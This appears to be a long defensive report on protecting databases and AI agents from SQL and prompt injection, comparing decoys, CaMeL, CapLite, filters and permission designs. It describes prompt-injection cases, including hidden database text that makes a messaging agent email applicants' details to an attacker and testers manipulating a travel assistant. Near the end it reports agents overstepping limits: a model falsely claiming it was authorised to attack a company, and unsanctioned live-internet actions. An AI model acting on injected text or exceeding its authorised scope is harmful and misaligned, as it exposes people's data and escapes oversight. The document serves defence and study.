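The request selects an entry from the list, but none of the request's text enters the command. This prevents the kind of flaw Lilli had. Kiledjian's *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* recommends a targeted review of any application that builds queries from the field names in a request.

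Some companies use stored procedures instead, which keep the SQL inside the database. OWASP considers these equally effective if programmers write them safely, but warns that some companies using Microsoft's SQL Server gave their web applications the database owner's role just so that they could run the procedures. An intruder on such a server gets full control of the database, when they might otherwise have only been able to read it.

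Neither method suits an endpoint that is meant to run any SQL it receives, like BCG's. That needs a login and a limited account.

OWASP's 2025 list has a new category that includes poor error handling. When something goes wrong, a visitor should see only a general apology and perhaps a reference number, while the details go to a staff log. Hiding the details would probably have made Lilli's flaw harder to exploit, though an attacker can still use blind injection, which doesn't need detailed error messages. The same category covers "failing open", such as when an application lets everyone in because the service that checks logins has crashed. The application should refuse requests instead.

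### Leaked passwords and old tokens

A secret scanner searches code for strings that look like passwords or keys, ideally before anyone publishes the code. It should also search the JavaScript that a website sends to visitors, which is where Bain's password was. The company has to cancel a leaked password as well as delete it from the code, because old versions and other people's copies still contain it.

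A scanner won't find tokens that an application writes to its own logs. The simplest fix is to stop logging them, and a short lifetime limits the damage if some are logged anyway. Bain's log held 36,869 tokens, each valid for a year. If the platform had issued them evenly over a year, a one-hour lifetime would have left an intruder with about four working tokens at any moment, rather than thousands. An intruder who kept reading the log could still collect new tokens as they were written.

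### Decoys

A company can also plant fake passwords, pages or servers, and treat anyone who touches them as an intruder. In three experiments from late 2026, decoys worked well only when they replaced the real flaw or when touching one cut the attacker off from the real system.

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, built a small data service with a debug page that leaked a working key. An agent running a small open model made 20 attempts under each of three conditions:

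| Debug page | Runs in which the agent exported the records | Runs in which the service cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 | 0 |
| Removed | 0 | 0 |
| Returns a fake key that triggers a block | 0 | 19 |

The fall to zero is unsurprising because the page was the service's only weakness and the agent's instructions pointed to it. The more useful comparison is between the last two rows, where the fake key prevented no more thefts than removing the page but did identify the attacker. In a separate test on a cloud server, an alert from a decoy login blocked even a client with a valid key within about 0.3 seconds, while all 100 requests from another client went through.

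In an earlier trial, Ghifiardi placed decoys beside the leak, but the agent ignored them and took the real key. In a later trial, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key fetched the debug page, used the fake key it found there instead, and lost its access. Ghifiardi therefore recommends short, reversible blocks for services with AI clients.

A larger test had a similar result for decoys placed beside a real flaw. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) put a decoy endpoint next to one with a genuine SQL injection flaw and tested eight kinds of agent against them. The decoy adapted its responses to each agent, but the agents still exploited the real flaw in 38 of 48 runs (79.2%), compared with 46 of 48 (95.8%) without the decoy. Two of the eight agents accounted for most of the drop. Claude Code succeeded every time with or without the decoy.

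In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) used decoys to decide which visitors should lose access to the real application. Before any attack, a language model read the application's source, predicted where attackers would strike and planned fake pages and credentials. Ordinary software then monitored the traffic. Once a visitor touched a decoy or attacked a predicted weak point, every later request from that visitor went to an isolated copy of the application.

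| Attacker and targets | Real systems compromised, no defence | With decoys and rerouting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 critical web flaws | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 flaws | 20 | 0 (31 valid runs) |
| ARTEX, 20 new flaws | 15 | 0 |

ARTEX is an open-source attack program that criminals and spies were using within weeks of its release in July 2026. In these tests it ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In 26 of its runs against the defended applications, its exploit worked on a decoy copy rather than the real application. The defense typically began rerouting ARTEX to the copy after five or six requests, less than half a minute into the attack. Planning the decoys cost about $2 per application.

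This is the strongest measured result for any defence against autonomous agents in these experiments, but Roh and colleagues didn't compare it with blocking the same visitors, which might have worked just as well. In the tests, the software could also treat all of an attacker's requests as coming from one visitor, whereas on a real site an attacker who switched to a new address would start afresh. A customer whom the software misjudged would be stuck in a fake shop, because the software never moves anyone back. It didn't misjudge an automated visitor that only followed links, but real customers also log in, search and upload files.

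### Narrow accounts and row-level limits

If an attacker gets a command into the database, the service account's permissions determine what data comes back. OWASP advises starting each account with no permissions and adding those it needs, rather than starting with broad access and removing some. The database can let a sign-up page add users while blocking a login page from doing so only if the two pages use separate database accounts.

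Giving every endpoint its own account can mean managing hundreds of accounts, so a company might reasonably let endpoints that do similar work share one. Separate accounts also help less against an attacker who takes over the web server, since the server may store every account's password.

Some pages need access to a table that holds many customers' data. The toy shop's order-history page has to read the order table, because any customer may use the page. Row-level permissions can limit each request to the orders of the customer who made it. A flaw in the page might then expose one customer's 12 orders instead of a million.

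To apply this rule, the database has to identify the customer making the request. If the application passes the customer's number through a setting that the service account can change, an injected command may be able to change that setting too. The rule also has to apply to the account the agent uses. In the Supabase demonstration, the agent's account bypassed row-level security altogether.

For simpler cases, OWASP suggests a view, which is a saved query that programs can read like a table. The shop could give its delivery-tracking page a view with order numbers and delivery dates but no names or addresses. Analysts who need every row can sometimes use a view without the sensitive columns.

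### System prompts outside the main database

CodeWall says an attacker could have rewritten Lilli's system prompts because they were in the same database as the chats. Kiledjian recommends version control, monitoring and checks for unauthorised changes. The toy shop could keep its assistant's instructions with its program code, where a second person approves each change, and load them when the assistant starts. The website's database account would then be unable to change them.

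The shop can also store a hash of the approved system prompt, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits a single character, and regularly compare it with the hash of the prompt in use. The stored hash has to be somewhere the intruder can't write, or they could replace it along with the prompt. None of this stops someone from manipulating the assistant through a support ticket, because that attack leaves the system prompt unchanged.

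### Limits on how much anyone can read

OWASP's guidance, as copied in Cornucopia's *Injection*, recommends limiting the number of records a query can return, to prevent mass disclosure. An attacker who can rewrite the query may be able to remove a limit written inside it, so the shop should also count rows somewhere the query can't affect, such as in a program between the application and the database.

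If a search normally shows 20 products, a real shopper would rarely trigger an alert set at 1,000 rows a minute. But the alert would miss an attacker who reads slowly or wants only a few valuable rows. BCG's list of 399 employees and their client cases, for example, would fit well under the limit. Blind injection may return no rows, so the shop should also watch for unusual numbers of requests and errors.

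### The ten tables under three defences

In the original example, a flaw in the toy shop's search exposed 15 million rows. Of these, 10 million were in the shop's ten tables and 5 million were in a delivery system that the attacker could enter with a manager's token from the log. Suppose the shop leaves the flaw in place and adds only one defence, which could be a short token lifetime, a limit of 1,000 rows a minute, or an account for the search that can read only the product table.

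If tokens are short-lived, the manager's token has expired and the delivery system is safe, unless the log also holds a fresh one. With only the volume limit, suppose an alert goes off and staff block the attacker after two hours. By then the attacker has read 120,000 of the shop's rows. If one of them contains the manager's token, the attacker can still read the whole delivery system, which has no such limit.

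| Defence | Rows from the shop | Rows from the delivery system | Total | Rows that shoppers couldn't already see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 15,000,000 | 14,000,000 |
| Short-lived tokens | 10,000,000 | 0 | 10,000,000 | 9,000,000 |
| Volume limit, attacker blocked after two hours | 120,000 | 5,000,000 | 5,120,000 | up to 5,120,000 |
| Account that reads only products | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

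The narrow account reduces the exposure most. It also works without monitoring, whereas the amount exposed under the volume limit depends on how quickly staff respond. If they never responded, the attacker could read all ten tables in about a week.

Short-lived tokens and the volume limit would together cut the total to 120,000 rows. That is fewer than the million rows the narrow account would still expose, but all 120,000 could be customer records, while the million are products anyone can look up. However, the narrow account protects only the search. A flaw in the order-history page would still expose orders, so the other two defences are also worth having.

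### Logs that an intruder can't rewrite

OWASP considers even excellent logs of little value for spotting an attack if they don't trigger alerts. Logs can still help investigators work out afterwards what an intruder read, but an intruder with broad write access might delete them.

Ghifiardi's lab protected its logs with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before it. If someone alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches the hash stored in entry 501. Ghifiardi acknowledges that an intruder who controls the whole log can get around this by recalculating every later hash. The shop should therefore send each entry straight to a separate system, using an account that can add entries but can't change or delete them. An intruder could still block new entries, so the shop should also set an alert to trigger if entries suddenly stop.

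### Should agents replace the yearly human test?

Many companies hire people to test their systems once a year. TechRadar's *The next evolution of the penetration test must include agentic AI* calls such a test a snapshot of systems that change by the hour, and argues for continuous testing by agents. If a flaw appears on a random day and the next test catches it, the flaw stays open for an average of six months with yearly tests and three and a half days with weekly tests.

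This calculation assumes that the agent can recognise the flaw. Agents often fail repeatedly on the same target, particularly with business-logic flaws. If the agent misses the flaw every time, weekly testing is no better than a yearly test that finds it.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) reports the best direct comparison. Ten professionals and several agents did the same task on a university's live network of about 8,000 machines, and the researchers scored each finding on its difficulty and severity. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall. Together the professionals found 49 different flaws, but none found more than 13, so a company that hires one tester a year is probably missing many flaws.

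ARTEMIS submitted 11 findings in each of two set-ups; 82% were valid in one and 55% in the other. Eight of the ten professionals submitted no false findings. At ARTEMIS's rates, a weekly test would produce two to five false findings each time, or roughly 100 to 260 a year. If each took two hours to check, checking them would take the company 200 to 520 hours a year, though staff would soon learn to recognise the ones that recurred.

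Some ARTEMIS set-ups cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. That comparison probably makes the agent look cheaper than it was, because a researcher watched it the whole time, ready to stop it, while a university staff member monitored the network. The models were from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

Companies that sell testing tend to recommend the kind they sell. Synack offers both agents and human researchers, and *Agentic AI Pen Testing*, by its chief executive, Kaplan (2026), recommends that agents do most of the work and people validate it. YesWeHack runs programmes that pay people for finding flaws, and its *COST, AI frontier models and more* warns that continuous testing will produce more findings for staff to deal with. Both points are reasonable, and neither company argues for removing people altogether.

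Independent evidence also favours combining AI and human testers. *The Role of AI in Modern Penetration Testing* (2025), a review of earlier research, found that AI mostly speeds up human testers' work rather than replacing them. It also raised concerns that many AI tools scan by brute force, whereas people tend to probe more discreetly. A noisy test is weak evidence of whether the defenders would notice a quiet intruder. In a live hacking competition in 2025, the agent that Deng and colleagues built broke into all eight of the easy and medium machines, two of the three hard ones, and neither of the two hardest.

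A sensible arrangement would be to run agents after every significant code change, as teiss' *AI and the future of pentesting* proposes, and keep a periodic human test to examine business logic and check whether the defenders respond. A company can also give its agents the source code, which outside attackers usually lack. A tester writing for SANS, a security training organisation, describes working this way for fifteen months. The agent looks for flaws in the code, then writes exploits and runs them under human supervision.

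### The cost of fixing flaws in a hurry

More testing also leads to more repairs, and hasty repairs can cause damage. In *'A failure of implementation'*, Forlini (2026) reports that a spokesperson for US Senator Mark Warner's team linked botched patches to outages at the National Security Agency and several banks in November 2026. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams don't always have time to test every update fully. He still considers this phase necessary, and compares it to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse.

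Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had warned companies to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI uncovers more flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled "Vulnerability Patch Wave"* reports that the agency advised patching internet-facing systems first and then working inwards. That advice mainly concerns products from outside suppliers. The flaws at McKinsey, BCG and Bain were apparently in the companies' own applications, so each company had to find and write the fix itself rather than install a supplier's patch.

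*Frontier AI* (2026), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, calls effective security controls the best line of defence as new flaws keep emerging. Controls that limit access also give programmers more time to test a repair. The toy shop's programmers can spend a day checking that their fix doesn't break the website if the search can read only the product table. If it can read all ten tables, they have to rush the fix, take the search offline or leave 14 million private rows exposed for another day.

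## Limiting what an agent with access can be made to do

Narrow database permissions protect the data an agent doesn't need. A support assistant does need some private data, though, and it has to read whatever customers write. Developers can't guarantee that a model will ignore malicious instructions in that text, so most of the stronger defences limit what the agent can do if it follows them.

### Why a prompt can't have placeholders

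A language model has no equivalent of the parameterised query, because it receives everything as one sequence of tokens. A programmer can put a customer's ticket between markers and label it as data, but the markers are tokens too. The model may have learned to treat the marked text as data, but nothing guarantees that it will.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C argues that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, because inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'". *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) similarly contrasts SQL, which has a well-defined parser and so needs only a fix to the syntax, with models, whose behaviour is opaque and probabilistic.

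David C recommends that developers treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", assume that anyone whose text reaches the agent can use all its tools, and ask what the worst result would be. If the organisation can't accept that risk, a language model may be the wrong choice. He also passes on a rule that when a model reads someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent that reads a stranger's ticket could then do only what the stranger could do.

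His claim that SQL injection is now rare on websites seems optimistic, since it ranks second in MITRE's 2025 list. But a programmer who finds a SQL injection flaw can remove it completely.

### Acting as the person who asked

Many agents use one shared account for all users. The toy shop's assistant could instead use the permissions of whoever is asking, so a request from customer 1041 could return only that customer's rows. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends checking who an agent is acting for, because a valid credential doesn't establish which actions someone has authorised.

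The database enforces this limit even if the model follows every instruction in a hostile text. Nobody seems to have measured how many fewer tasks the assistant completes as a result. The drop should be small when customers ask about their own orders, but the assistant could no longer answer questions that depend on other people's data, such as how long deliveries to a particular town usually take.

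This defence fails when the person asking has broad access and someone else wrote the hostile text. In the Supabase demonstration, a developer asked for the latest tickets, and the attacker had written one of them. If the developer's account could read everything, running the agent under that account would have made no difference. The rule that David C passes on would have helped, because the agent would have had only the ticket writer's permissions.

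### A fixed list of queries

An agent that can write any SQL can request any data its account can read. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe a stricter design in which the model only chooses from actions that programmers wrote in advance. The toy shop might offer three:

```
order_status(order_number)
return_policy()
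pass_to_staff()
```

The order lookup runs a parameterised query, and the model supplies only the order number. The result goes straight to the customer, not back to the model, so hostile text in the database can't influence what the model does next. Hostile text in a ticket can still make the model choose the wrong action or order number. Each action therefore has to be safe for any customer to trigger, and the code has to check that the customer owns the order.

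How much usefulness an agent loses under these restrictions depends on how predictable its work is, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues don't measure the loss. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* objects that developers have to predict all the data that future tasks will need. That may be manageable for a support desk, where most tickets are about deliveries and returns, but an analyst's assistant would lose most of its usefulness.

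For agents used by analysts, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest letting the model write the query and the code that analyses the result, but never showing it the data. This prevents hostile text in the database from reaching the model, but it also means the model can't notice that its first query returned too little and try another.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

In 2023, Simon Willison proposed splitting an assistant between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and calls the tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The privileged model can pass on the quarantined model's results but never reads them.

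*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a gap in this design. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Hostile text in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead, and the privileged model then sends the document there without seeing the change.

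CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, closes the gap by tracking where each piece of data came from. Suppose an employee of the toy shop asks it to tell the customer who wrote ticket 88 when their order will arrive. The privileged model writes a short program before anything opens the ticket:

```
ticket = read_ticket(88)
number = reader("Find the order number", ticket)
order  = get_order(number)
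send_message(ticket.sender, order.delivery_date)
```

Here "reader" is the quarantined model. Ordinary software runs the program line by line and records the source of each value and who may see it. The order number came from the ticket, so the software treats it as untrusted. Before sending the message, it checks the shop's policy, for example that an order's details may go only to the customer who placed it. If the ticket tricked the reader into returning another customer's order number, the software blocks the message.

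CaMeL guarantees that the ticket can't add a step to the program. Hostile text may still be able to misuse the existing steps, depending on the policies, which someone has to write and maintain.

Researchers have measured how much CaMeL hinders agents by counting how many ordinary tasks they complete with and without it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it on teams of agents, and *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested it on single agents using 15 open models, most of them small enough for a company to run cheaply itself.

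| Test | Model | Completed without CaMeL | Completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial maintenance tasks | GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% |
| Industrial maintenance tasks | Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% |
| Office, banking and travel tasks | GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| Office, banking and travel tasks | GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Similar tasks, single agents | 15 open models, average | 59.4% | 24.9% |

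Most of the losses in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests came from the agent planning before it saw the data. For example, if an order was split into two parcels and the program didn't allow for that, the agent can't add a second lookup. Stronger models generally lost less, though Fable 5 lost 21 points on the maintenance tasks. These tests used no security policies, so more tasks might fail if a company added them.

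Other results also suggest that defences can make agents much less capable or much slower. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but that version completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own, less rigid design. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports average running times of 165 and 105 seconds per task on two models, at least ten times as long as without a defence.

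The benefit depends on how easily hostile text fools the model. Across five models, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL cut the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. But GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so on that test adding it reduced completed work by 13 points with no measured gain in security. The attacks were fixed in advance, and the researchers warn that stronger ones might well have succeeded. Choosing a more capable model isn't a reliable alternative, since Dziemian and colleagues found that resistance depends more on a model's family and training than on its general ability.

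### How untrusted text becomes an instruction again

The attacks that still succeeded in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests all exploited the handover between agents. In one demonstration, where each agent used CaMeL, an orchestrating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then told a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the database. It changed neither the database agent's plan nor the orchestrator's, but the orchestrator put the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request, including the hidden instruction, as coming from its user. The messaging agent then emailed the applicants' details to the attacker as well as to the colleague.

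The researchers' fix gives each agent two separate inputs, one for instructions and one for data, and the software refuses any instruction that contains data from a tool. No attack succeeded against this version. On the office, banking and travel tasks, GPT-5.5's completion rate fell further, from 73.2% to 66.0%. The software can also miss some indirect dependencies, such as a value that depends on which branch of the program ran, so the guarantee holds only if the tracking is complete.

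Another weakness of some defences is that they rely on the agent's own model to write the security rules. Xu and colleagues tested one of these, Progent, which has the model specify the tool calls a task should allow and then enforces those rules. Progent cut the overall attack success rate from 16.7% to 4.9%, but some attacks still succeeded on 14 of the 15 models. The rules could also be too strict, and blocked many of the calls that agents tried to make.

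The CapLite defence works out its rules from the tools' descriptions. The agent has to commit to all its changes and messages before it reads anything, and each recipient, amount or record must appear in the user's own request. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded. An agent with CapLite used fewer tokens than one with no defence, but completed only 28.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 59.4% without it.

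CapLite doesn't restrict the wording of a message. In the toy shop, the attacker may be the customer who is supposed to receive the reply, so a check on the recipient would pass. The message could still include other customers' addresses if the agent could read them.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler test that a company can apply to a design before building it. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

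- It processes text that an outsider could have written.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

The rule builds on Willison's three conditions for data theft, but its third property also covers changes to data. It would therefore prohibit the agent that TrendAI tricked into encrypting customers' email addresses, even though the agent didn't need to send anything out to do this.

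If a task needs all three properties, Meta says a person should supervise the agent, or the agent should start a new session with none of the earlier text. An agent can sometimes switch which properties it has partway through a task. For example, it might research a topic on the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens any internal files.

Removing a property blocks the most serious attacks without relying on the model's judgement. Meta's examples are hypothetical, and it gives no figures for how many tasks an agent can no longer do as a result. It also acknowledges that the rule doesn't stop an agent from giving false answers or making its own mistakes.

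The hardest part may be deciding which text an outsider could have written. The toy shop's database is an internal system, but customers wrote the names, delivery notes and reviews in it, so an agent that reads only internal data could still encounter hostile text.

### Asking a person to approve

A company can require a person's approval before an agent sends a message, pays money or deletes a record. This protects the company only if the person notices an unsafe action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. An attacker can also hide stolen data in a draft email using characters that don't appear on the screen.

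Suppose the toy shop's assistant writes 1,000 replies a day. If an employee spends 30 seconds on each, checking them takes more than eight hours, and almost every reply is harmless. If the shop requires approval only for the 20 refunds above £50, checking takes ten minutes and the employee is more likely to read each request properly. But the other 980 replies could still leak data, so the shop must also limit what the assistant can read.

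Requiring approval also causes tasks to fail when nobody is there to give it. CapLite asks the user to confirm a recipient whose address appears only in the data. Xu and colleagues left these requests unanswered and counted the tasks as failures. These tasks made up 8% to 12% of CapLite's failures on ordinary tasks.

### Filters that pass fixed tests

A filter, or classifier, is usually another model that reads text entering or leaving the agent and blocks anything that looks like an attack. Filters are popular because a company can add one without redesigning the agent.

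Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against attackers who kept adjusting their text. The original researchers had mostly reported success rates near zero for attacks, using fixed collections of hostile text. Against adaptive attackers, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time:

| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
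| Marking untrusted text, or repeating the user's request after it | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Training the model to ignore instructions in data (MetaSecAlign) | 2% | 96% |
| Three filters | Not given here | Above 90% |
| A fourth filter, PIGuard | Not given here | 71% |

The automated attacker could see each filter's confidence score, which a real outsider usually can't. But human attackers in a competition of more than 500 people also got past the filters. Many successful messages looked like ordinary business notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked genuine ones. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

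Filters can also block a lot of legitimate work. *The Price of Safety* (2026) cites an older test in which a detector's false alarms cut the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o completed from 69.0% to 41.5%.

VentureBeat reports Anthropic's own figures for repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.6. When the agent operated a graphical interface, at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards. The two settings differ in many ways, but the gap suggests that restricting an agent's environment can help more than adding a filter.

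### Milliman's travel assistant

The consulting firm Milliman built a fictional assistant for booking holidays in Cornwall and protected it mainly with one check on whether each request was about travel. Milliman's *Securing AI agents* (2026) describes how testers from DeepKeep, a security company, got around it. They persuaded the assistant to reveal the SQL query it had used, insert fake records and add a column to the hotels table. (For the column, Milliman cites the assistant's own confirmation, which is weaker evidence than a check of the table would be.)

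The requests looked like travel requests, so checking their topic couldn't show that they were harmful. A booking assistant's database account also didn't need permission to change the structure of a table. Removing that permission would have stopped the change whatever the customer wrote.

In Milliman's own test, a hotel owner added a fake official notice to the hotel's database entry saying that competing hotels had lost their licences. When another customer asked about rooms, the assistant repeated this as fact. A filter on that customer's message would not have flagged it.

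Milliman then tried DeepKeep's commercial filter on incoming messages. It caught 94% of attacks but also blocked 4% of legitimate requests. If the toy shop received 1,000 tickets a day, five of them hostile, the filter would catch nearly all five but also block about 40 genuine tickets. An attacker could also keep rewording a ticket until one got through. Milliman recommends adding monitoring and checks on tool calls and the assistant's output. The checks on tool calls are probably the most useful, because ordinary code can enforce them.

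### OWASP and government guidance

OWASP has a separate top ten for agentic applications, labelled the 2026 edition. It starts with hostile text that changes an agent's goal, then covers misuse of legitimate tools and abuse of the agent's identity and permissions. According to Aikido, the list also introduces "least agency", the principle that an agent should have only the autonomy it needs for a safe, limited task. Restricting an agent to a fixed list of actions follows this principle closely, but in the experiments this could have serious drawbacks, especially with smaller models.

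On 1 May, CISA (2026) and five partner agencies, from the US and four allied countries, published the joint guide *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. The agencies tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" (quoted by TinyFish). According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, they also recommend building in security controls from the start and introducing agents gradually, beginning with lower-risk tasks.

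The research supports containing the risk but gives reasons to doubt other parts of this advice. Reversibility helps if an agent issues a wrong refund, but nobody can reverse a leak of customers' addresses. A trial on low-risk tasks that passes without incident is also weak evidence of security, because a defence can look nearly perfect until someone adapts an attack to it. The guidance presents its caution as necessary "until" security practices and evaluation methods mature. The UK's NCSC helped write the guidance, but five months earlier David C had argued on the NCSC's blog that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

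### A support agent before and after redesign

In the toy shop's original design, one agent reads each ticket, writes and runs its own SQL under an account that can read the records of all 1,000,000 customers, and posts the reply. It can also issue refunds. The agent has all three of Meta's properties, and the hostile ticket about a cracked teapot can make it publish other people's addresses.

A safer version combines a fixed list of actions with a separate model for reading tickets:

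1. The customer logs in, and ordinary code takes the customer number from the login, never from the ticket.
2. A model with no tools reads the ticket. It can return only a category from a fixed list and an order number made up of digits.
3. Code runs a fixed query for that category, using an account that can read only the columns these queries need:

```
SELECT item, status, delivery_date FROM order_summary
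WHERE order_id = ? AND customer_id = ?
```

4. Code puts the result into a reply that an employee wrote in advance.
5. If the customer wants a refund, the refund endpoint checks the £50 limit. Above that, an employee sees the order and amount directly from the database, without a summary by the model, and decides whether to approve it.

The shop could use a second model to write friendlier replies. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend hiding the customer's original message from this model, so that it receives only the category and the query's result. The query should also leave out names and delivery notes, because customers write those. Code can add the name to the greeting afterwards.

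Suppose the attacker sends the same ticket and completely fools the first model. The model still can't write SQL or post a reply. If it returns a stranger's order number, the query finds no match, because the customer number comes from the attacker's own login. At worst, the attacker gets an irrelevant answer about one of their own orders. David C advises watching for failed tool calls, since attackers usually need several attempts. The shop should therefore also raise an alert if one customer's tickets keep producing order numbers that don't match.

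| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| What reads the ticket | An agent with database access | A model with no tools |
| Who writes the SQL | The agent | A programmer, in advance |
| Customers whose data a hostile ticket can reach | 1,000,000 | 1, the sender |
| Refunds above £50 | The agent can get around the limit | An employee decides |

The redesign makes the assistant less capable. If a quarter of the 1,000 daily tickets fit no category and each takes an employee four minutes, the shop needs about 17 hours of staff time a day to answer them. The shop must also keep those tickets away from any staff assistant that can read the whole customer table, because that assistant would have the same weakness as the original agent.

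## Authorising, confining and reporting autonomous tests

A company can test its defences by having an agent attack them, but a careless test can cause the kind of leak it was meant to prevent. The tester needs written permission for specific systems and a stronger control than a prompt to keep the agent within them. The agent should read as few real records as possible, and someone should watch it and be able to stop it. Other people should be able to check afterwards what the agent did.

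### Whose permission counts

If the toy shop hires a tester, the written permission should list the exact addresses the agent may attack, the dates, the forbidden methods, the maximum number of customer records it may read, and a phone number that someone answers at night. The tester should also list the network addresses the attack will come from, so that the shop can tell the test from a real attack. If the exercise also tests the defenders, one senior person can keep those source addresses to themselves.

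CodeWall's agent proposed McKinsey as a target for testing because the firm had a public disclosure policy. Such a policy permits testing only under its terms, so before the attack a person should check whether the policy covers the system, allows automated attacks, and lets testers read real people's records to prove a flaw.

Agents are unreliable at judging whether they are authorised to attack a target. In Anthropic's replays, Opus 4.7 usually wrote that it had permission to attack a real company, although nobody had given it any. An agent can reasonably suggest a target, but its suggestion doesn't authorise an attack.

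In its statement about the incident, McKinsey groups the researcher with "any other" unauthorised party, which suggests the firm didn't regard the test as authorised. But CodeWall's founder says McKinsey's staff proofread CodeWall's post. The firm seems to have tolerated the test without endorsing it, which is an uncomfortable basis for attacking a live database.

### Cathedral's route into Anthropic

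Cathedral, a security startup founded in 2026 by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, had a clearer invitation because it ran its agents under a programme through which Anthropic lets outsiders test its systems. In October, Cathedral said the agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents exploited flaws in third-party software for administration, sales, HR and IT.

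In a draft report reviewed by the Washington Post, Cathedral says the agents reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral argues that ordinary weaknesses in business software are enough to endanger even the most advanced organisations.

Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but called it limited. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Post's story, the systems held some business contact details for customers and partners, and basic user account records. Anthropic says Cathedral didn't reach customers' conversations with Claude, the company's AI code or its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It closed the route Cathedral had used, informed federal officials and switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a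 fix.

The two companies also describe the speed of the attack differently. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral spent days attacking Anthropic's own software before giving up and turning to a supplier's. Both accounts could be right if Cathedral's figure of 12 hours covers only the route that worked. Anthropic also says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It is unclear from this statement how much the monitoring missed.

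Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, not fully following the bug-bounty rules (the conditions for paying outsiders who find flaws), and not disclosing everything it did inside Anthropic's systems. Cathedral replies that it kept data access to the absolute minimum, in line with good research practice. The press accounts don't identify the rules in question or give the number of records the agents opened.

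Third-party software makes it harder to settle who can permit a test. Suppose a supplier runs the delivery system for the toy shop and many other shops. The toy shop can permit attacks on its own website, but normally not on the supplier's servers, which also hold other shops' data. If the toy shop had installed the supplier's program on its own server, it could generally permit a test of that copy. Neither company has named the suppliers, so outsiders can't tell which situation applied here. Cathedral says it notified the suppliers, but notice given after an attack doesn't authorise the attack.

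Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's invitation. He said the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, though many companies struggle with this. His view is useful because Cathedral and Anthropic both have a stake in the argument. Cathedral sells security tools, has contracts with at least three federal agencies and is valued at $1.4 billion, while Anthropic has an incentive to play down the intrusion.

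Stamos's criticism and Anthropic's complaint can both be correct. A tester can break the rules and still find a serious flaw.

### Limits in the network as well as the prompt

Authorising a test does little good if the agent acts outside the authorised scope. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran agents on two security challenges with internet access deliberately provided and the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes its finding of 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts. If each instance came from a different attempt, that is about one attempt in six.

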